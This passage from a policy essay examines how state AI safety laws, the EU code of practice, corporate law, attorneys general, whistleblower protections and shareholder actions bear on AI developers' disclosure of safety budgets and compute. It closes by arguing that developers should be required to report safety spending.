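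The main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists ten topics that a developer must cover in a published safety framework. They include security, internal governance and tests for dangerous capabilities, but not budgets, staff numbers or compute. New York and Illinois use nearly the same list.

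All three states also require developers to comply with their own frameworks, which gives written promises some legal force. Suppose Anthropic promised in its framework to spend 6% of its research compute on safety but spent 4%. Its research compute cost about $4.9 billion in 2025, by the rough estimate used earlier, so the shortfall would be about $98 million. California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

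The fines are small compared with what a developer could save by cutting safety spending, and a developer can avoid them by never committing to a specific amount. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That publication requirement would at least make it harder to drop a resource commitment quietly.

The three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If a company knowingly logged product training as safety work and published the inflated safety share, a state attorney general might be able to sue. The good-faith exception would probably cover an honest dispute over how to classify dual-purpose research.

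New York and Illinois will require developers to name some of their owners. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a private developer to name everyone with an interest of 5% or more, now or in the previous five years. A listed company must name only holders of 50% or more. Musk has about 82% of SpaceX's votes but only about 40% of its shares, so a listed SpaceX would have to name him only if the regulator counts votes rather than equity. Anthropic's Founder LLC raises the same problem, since it has 50.1% of general votes and no claim on profits. Neither state requires owners to list their other companies, though a regulator would need that information to look for tunnelling.

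Each state lets its regulator decide what the ownership statement must contain. The regulators could perhaps add questions about safety resources, although developers might object that this goes beyond what the legislatures intended.

### Illinois audits from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks and the law's other transparency rules. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest".

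The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. If the developer promised safety work a fixed share of compute in its framework, those materials should include compute records. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. An auditor could reasonably ask whether a safety chief who can't get compute has real authority, but the law doesn't require auditors to ask this.

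The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. A company could therefore redact compute figures as trade secrets, although it would normally have to describe and justify the redaction.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union comes closest to requiring information about safety resources. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.2 of the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, commits a company's management body to overseeing whether the people who manage serious risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This makes chip allocation a matter for the board as well as for technical staff.

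But a company can keep this commitment without telling anyone the figures. The code sets no minimum, and "appropriate" leaves a lot to the board's judgement.

Measure 7.3 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is more useful. It requires a developer to tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, in a report what access and other resources it gives its internal evaluation teams and outside evaluators. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office could compare two reports and ask why an evaluation team had lost compute. Research on controlling future models, like the Superalignment team's work, may not appear in the report, because the measure covers evaluation teams.

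The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on sale, while the public gets at most a summary with commercial secrets removed. Developers must also keep records of key decisions about risk and provide them on request.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains both measures, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules on these models. For SpaceX, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $560 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

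In September 2026, the heads of six US technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. Its commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. News reports on it do not mention any duty to disclose safety budgets.

| Rule | Duty to report safety budget or compute | Would it reveal tunnelling? | Would it reveal reallocation? |
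|---|---|---|---|
| Related-party disclosure | No | Yes, but not whether the price was fair | No |
| Segment reporting | Only if safety is a significant cost that top managers regularly review | Rarely | Possibly |
| Risk statements | No | Rarely | In general terms at most |
| Controlled-company exemptions | No | No, though independent directors still review deals | No |
| Delaware benefit report | No | No | Only if the board chooses to measure resources |
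| California SB 53 | No | No | Only if the framework contains a commitment |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, unless the regulator adds one | No, but it names some owners | Only if the framework contains a commitment |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | No, unless the regulator adds one | No, but it names some owners | An auditor could find a broken commitment |
| EU code of practice | A description of evaluation teams' resources, for the AI Office | No | Partly, to the regulator |
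| White House accord | None reported | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### What minority shareholders can do in Delaware

When a controlling owner is on both sides of a deal, Delaware courts traditionally require the owner to prove that the price and the bargaining were fair. Until 2025, an owner could avoid this test only with approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Delaware then changed its law so that either approval is enough for most deals, though an owner buying out the public shareholders still needs both.

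Suppose a founder's data centre rents chips to a developer at 30% above the market price. If a properly informed committee of independent directors approves the contract in good faith, the other shareholders can no longer make the founder prove that the price was fair. The committee's independence therefore matters, and at Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust might be more credible judges of a founder's deal than directors who owe their seats to the founders.

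Delaware also narrowed shareholders' access to company records in 2025. Shareholders can usually get board minutes and board papers, but they need a much stronger case to get emails or other internal records. If managers cut a safety team's compute without telling the board, shareholders may find no record of it. The EU code could help indirectly, because a board that oversees safety resources will probably receive papers about them.

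Courts rarely second-guess how directors divide a budget unless the directors have a conflict of interest. Directors can still be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a case to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, after contaminated products killed three people. Directors of an AI developer could face similar claims if they had no system for hearing about dangerous models. A board that received regular safety reports and chose a small safety budget would be much harder to sue.

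### Texas and SpaceX

SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas gives its shareholders fewer options. To sue on the company's behalf, SpaceX shareholders must hold at least 3% of its stock, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's stockholders need only $2 million of stock to sue over its public-benefit duty. SpaceX has no such duty, so its shareholders couldn't bring that kind of claim however much stock they owned.

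A 2025 Texas law also presumes that directors of listed companies acted in good faith and in the company's interest. Shareholders can overcome this presumption only with specific evidence of something like fraud or intentional misconduct, and the law generally excludes emails and text messages from the records they can request. If SpaceX overpaid for Valor's leases, an ordinary shareholder would have trouble getting the evidence and bringing the case.

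The 3% rule does not apply to investors' own claims under federal law that a prospectus misled them. But SpaceX disclosed the leases, and nobody has shown that it made a false statement about them.

### Attorneys general and OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and members of the public generally can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so state attorneys general do so on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can investigate the Foundation, demand records and ask a court to correct or remove directors who breach their duties. Both reviewed OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation and let it proceed after OpenAI made commitments about safety and the nonprofit's control.

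An attorney general could use these powers to obtain the compute records that OpenAI hasn't published. If the records showed that OpenAI's business had given its safety teams too little compute, the attorney general could ask why the Foundation's directors didn't intervene, since their committee can block actions on safety grounds. The business's own directors could not defend a cut by citing shareholders' returns because, as Fried and Reiter described, they have a duty to ignore investors on safety.

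These powers depend on an official deciding to use them. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so a successor may have other priorities. California's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack shows that its attorney general is at least willing to take OpenAI to court.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive promises to consumers, which might include false claims about safety. In 2012, Google paid a $22.5 million penalty to settle charges that it had violated the privacy of people using Apple's Safari browser, according to the Los Angeles Times. A case about a promise of research compute would be harder, because that promise is less closely related to what consumers buy than a promise about their privacy.

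### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission himself. He had given the nonprofit roughly $38 million in its early years and claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a promise to run it for the public's benefit. He sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. The claims that reached trial included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

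According to press reports, the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. If so, the trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to him. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk also owned a competing developer, so he stood to gain if a court restricted OpenAI. A donor with no such interest might be a more sympathetic plaintiff but could rarely afford to sue. The dispute was mainly about OpenAI's move towards profit, and a victory for Musk wouldn't necessarily have given OpenAI's safety researchers more computing power.

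### Protection for employees who report a cut

California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious AI incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the AI law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

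A safety researcher who thinks the compute budget is too small may not qualify, because they would need reasonable cause to believe that the shortage created a specific danger or violated the company's framework. A data-centre engineer who saw managers take chips from a safety team might not qualify either, because managing AI risk isn't the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer for reporting a breach.

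Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list of people to whom employees can report. These provisions don't clearly address the situation of the two OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators. The list matters more now that embedded evaluators depend on what staff tell them.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The reports could help a later suit against the directors, who would struggle to argue that they never heard about a problem. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

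Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties, including penalties against private companies. An employee who could prove that a developer had lied to investors about its safety spending might receive a reward. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

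### What happened when Meta's shareholders asked

Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, so a proposal he opposed would get only about 39% even if every other shareholder supported it. Since 2020, shareholders have repeatedly proposed that Meta report on child safety, and every proposal has failed. In 2024, the proposal received just under a fifth of all votes, which organisers said was a majority of the votes that insiders did not control.

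A Meta settlement of up to $18 billion was reported in August 2026. The terms are uncertain, and the final cost could be well below the maximum. If Meta paid the full amount, Zuckerberg would bear about $2.3 billion through his 13% stake, and the other shareholders, including those who had wanted more information about the risk, would bear about $15.7 billion.

Even so, we can't tell whether a report on child safety would have prevented that harm, because the proposals asked for disclosure, and Meta could have published the figures without changing its products. Lawsuits and regulators can impose costs that a controlling owner can't vote down, but usually after people have been hurt, which would be too late in the case of a catastrophic AI accident.

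### Should safety spending have its own line in the accounts?

Lawmakers could require every large developer to report each year how much money, compute and staff time it spends on safety. These reports would show when a developer moves resources between safety and other work, which most current rules don't reveal. They would also make lying riskier, because a false figure is easier to challenge in court than a vague statement that safety is a priority.

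US mining offers some evidence that where safety records are published affects how safely companies operate. Since 2010, listed mining companies have had to include safety violations in their financial reports, though the government already published the same records online. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that citations for violations at these companies' mines then fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Labour productivity fell by about 1%.

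AI developers would classify their own safety spending, unlike mining companies, which report violations found by government inspectors. A developer could therefore meet investors' or regulators' expectations by relabelling product research as safety work. Reporting safety spending as a separate line could also attract shareholders who wanted to cut it, although founders with voting control could ignore them. A disclosure rule in securities law would not cover private companies such as OpenAI, so the rule would have to be part of an AI law.

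Developers might also challenge the rule as compelled speech. US courts are more willing to let governments require factual and uncontroversial statements, but what counts as safety spending is controversial. A rule requiring developers to report the compute used for specified types of tests would be easier to defend than one requiring a single total for "safety".

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to disclosure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can disclose how it makes decisions without revealing what its models can do. They propose that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. These times would also show when a developer was shortening its tests, which a safety spending figure could miss. Developers could give detailed compute records to a regulator in confidence.

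On balance, the case for requiring developers to disclose safety spending is stronger than the case for a minimum safety budget, because a wrong definition of safety spending wastes less money in a disclosure rule. The definition should stay the same from year to year, and an independent auditor should check a sample of the projects behind the figures. Illinois has until its first audits in 2028 to add safety resources to what its auditors must examine.
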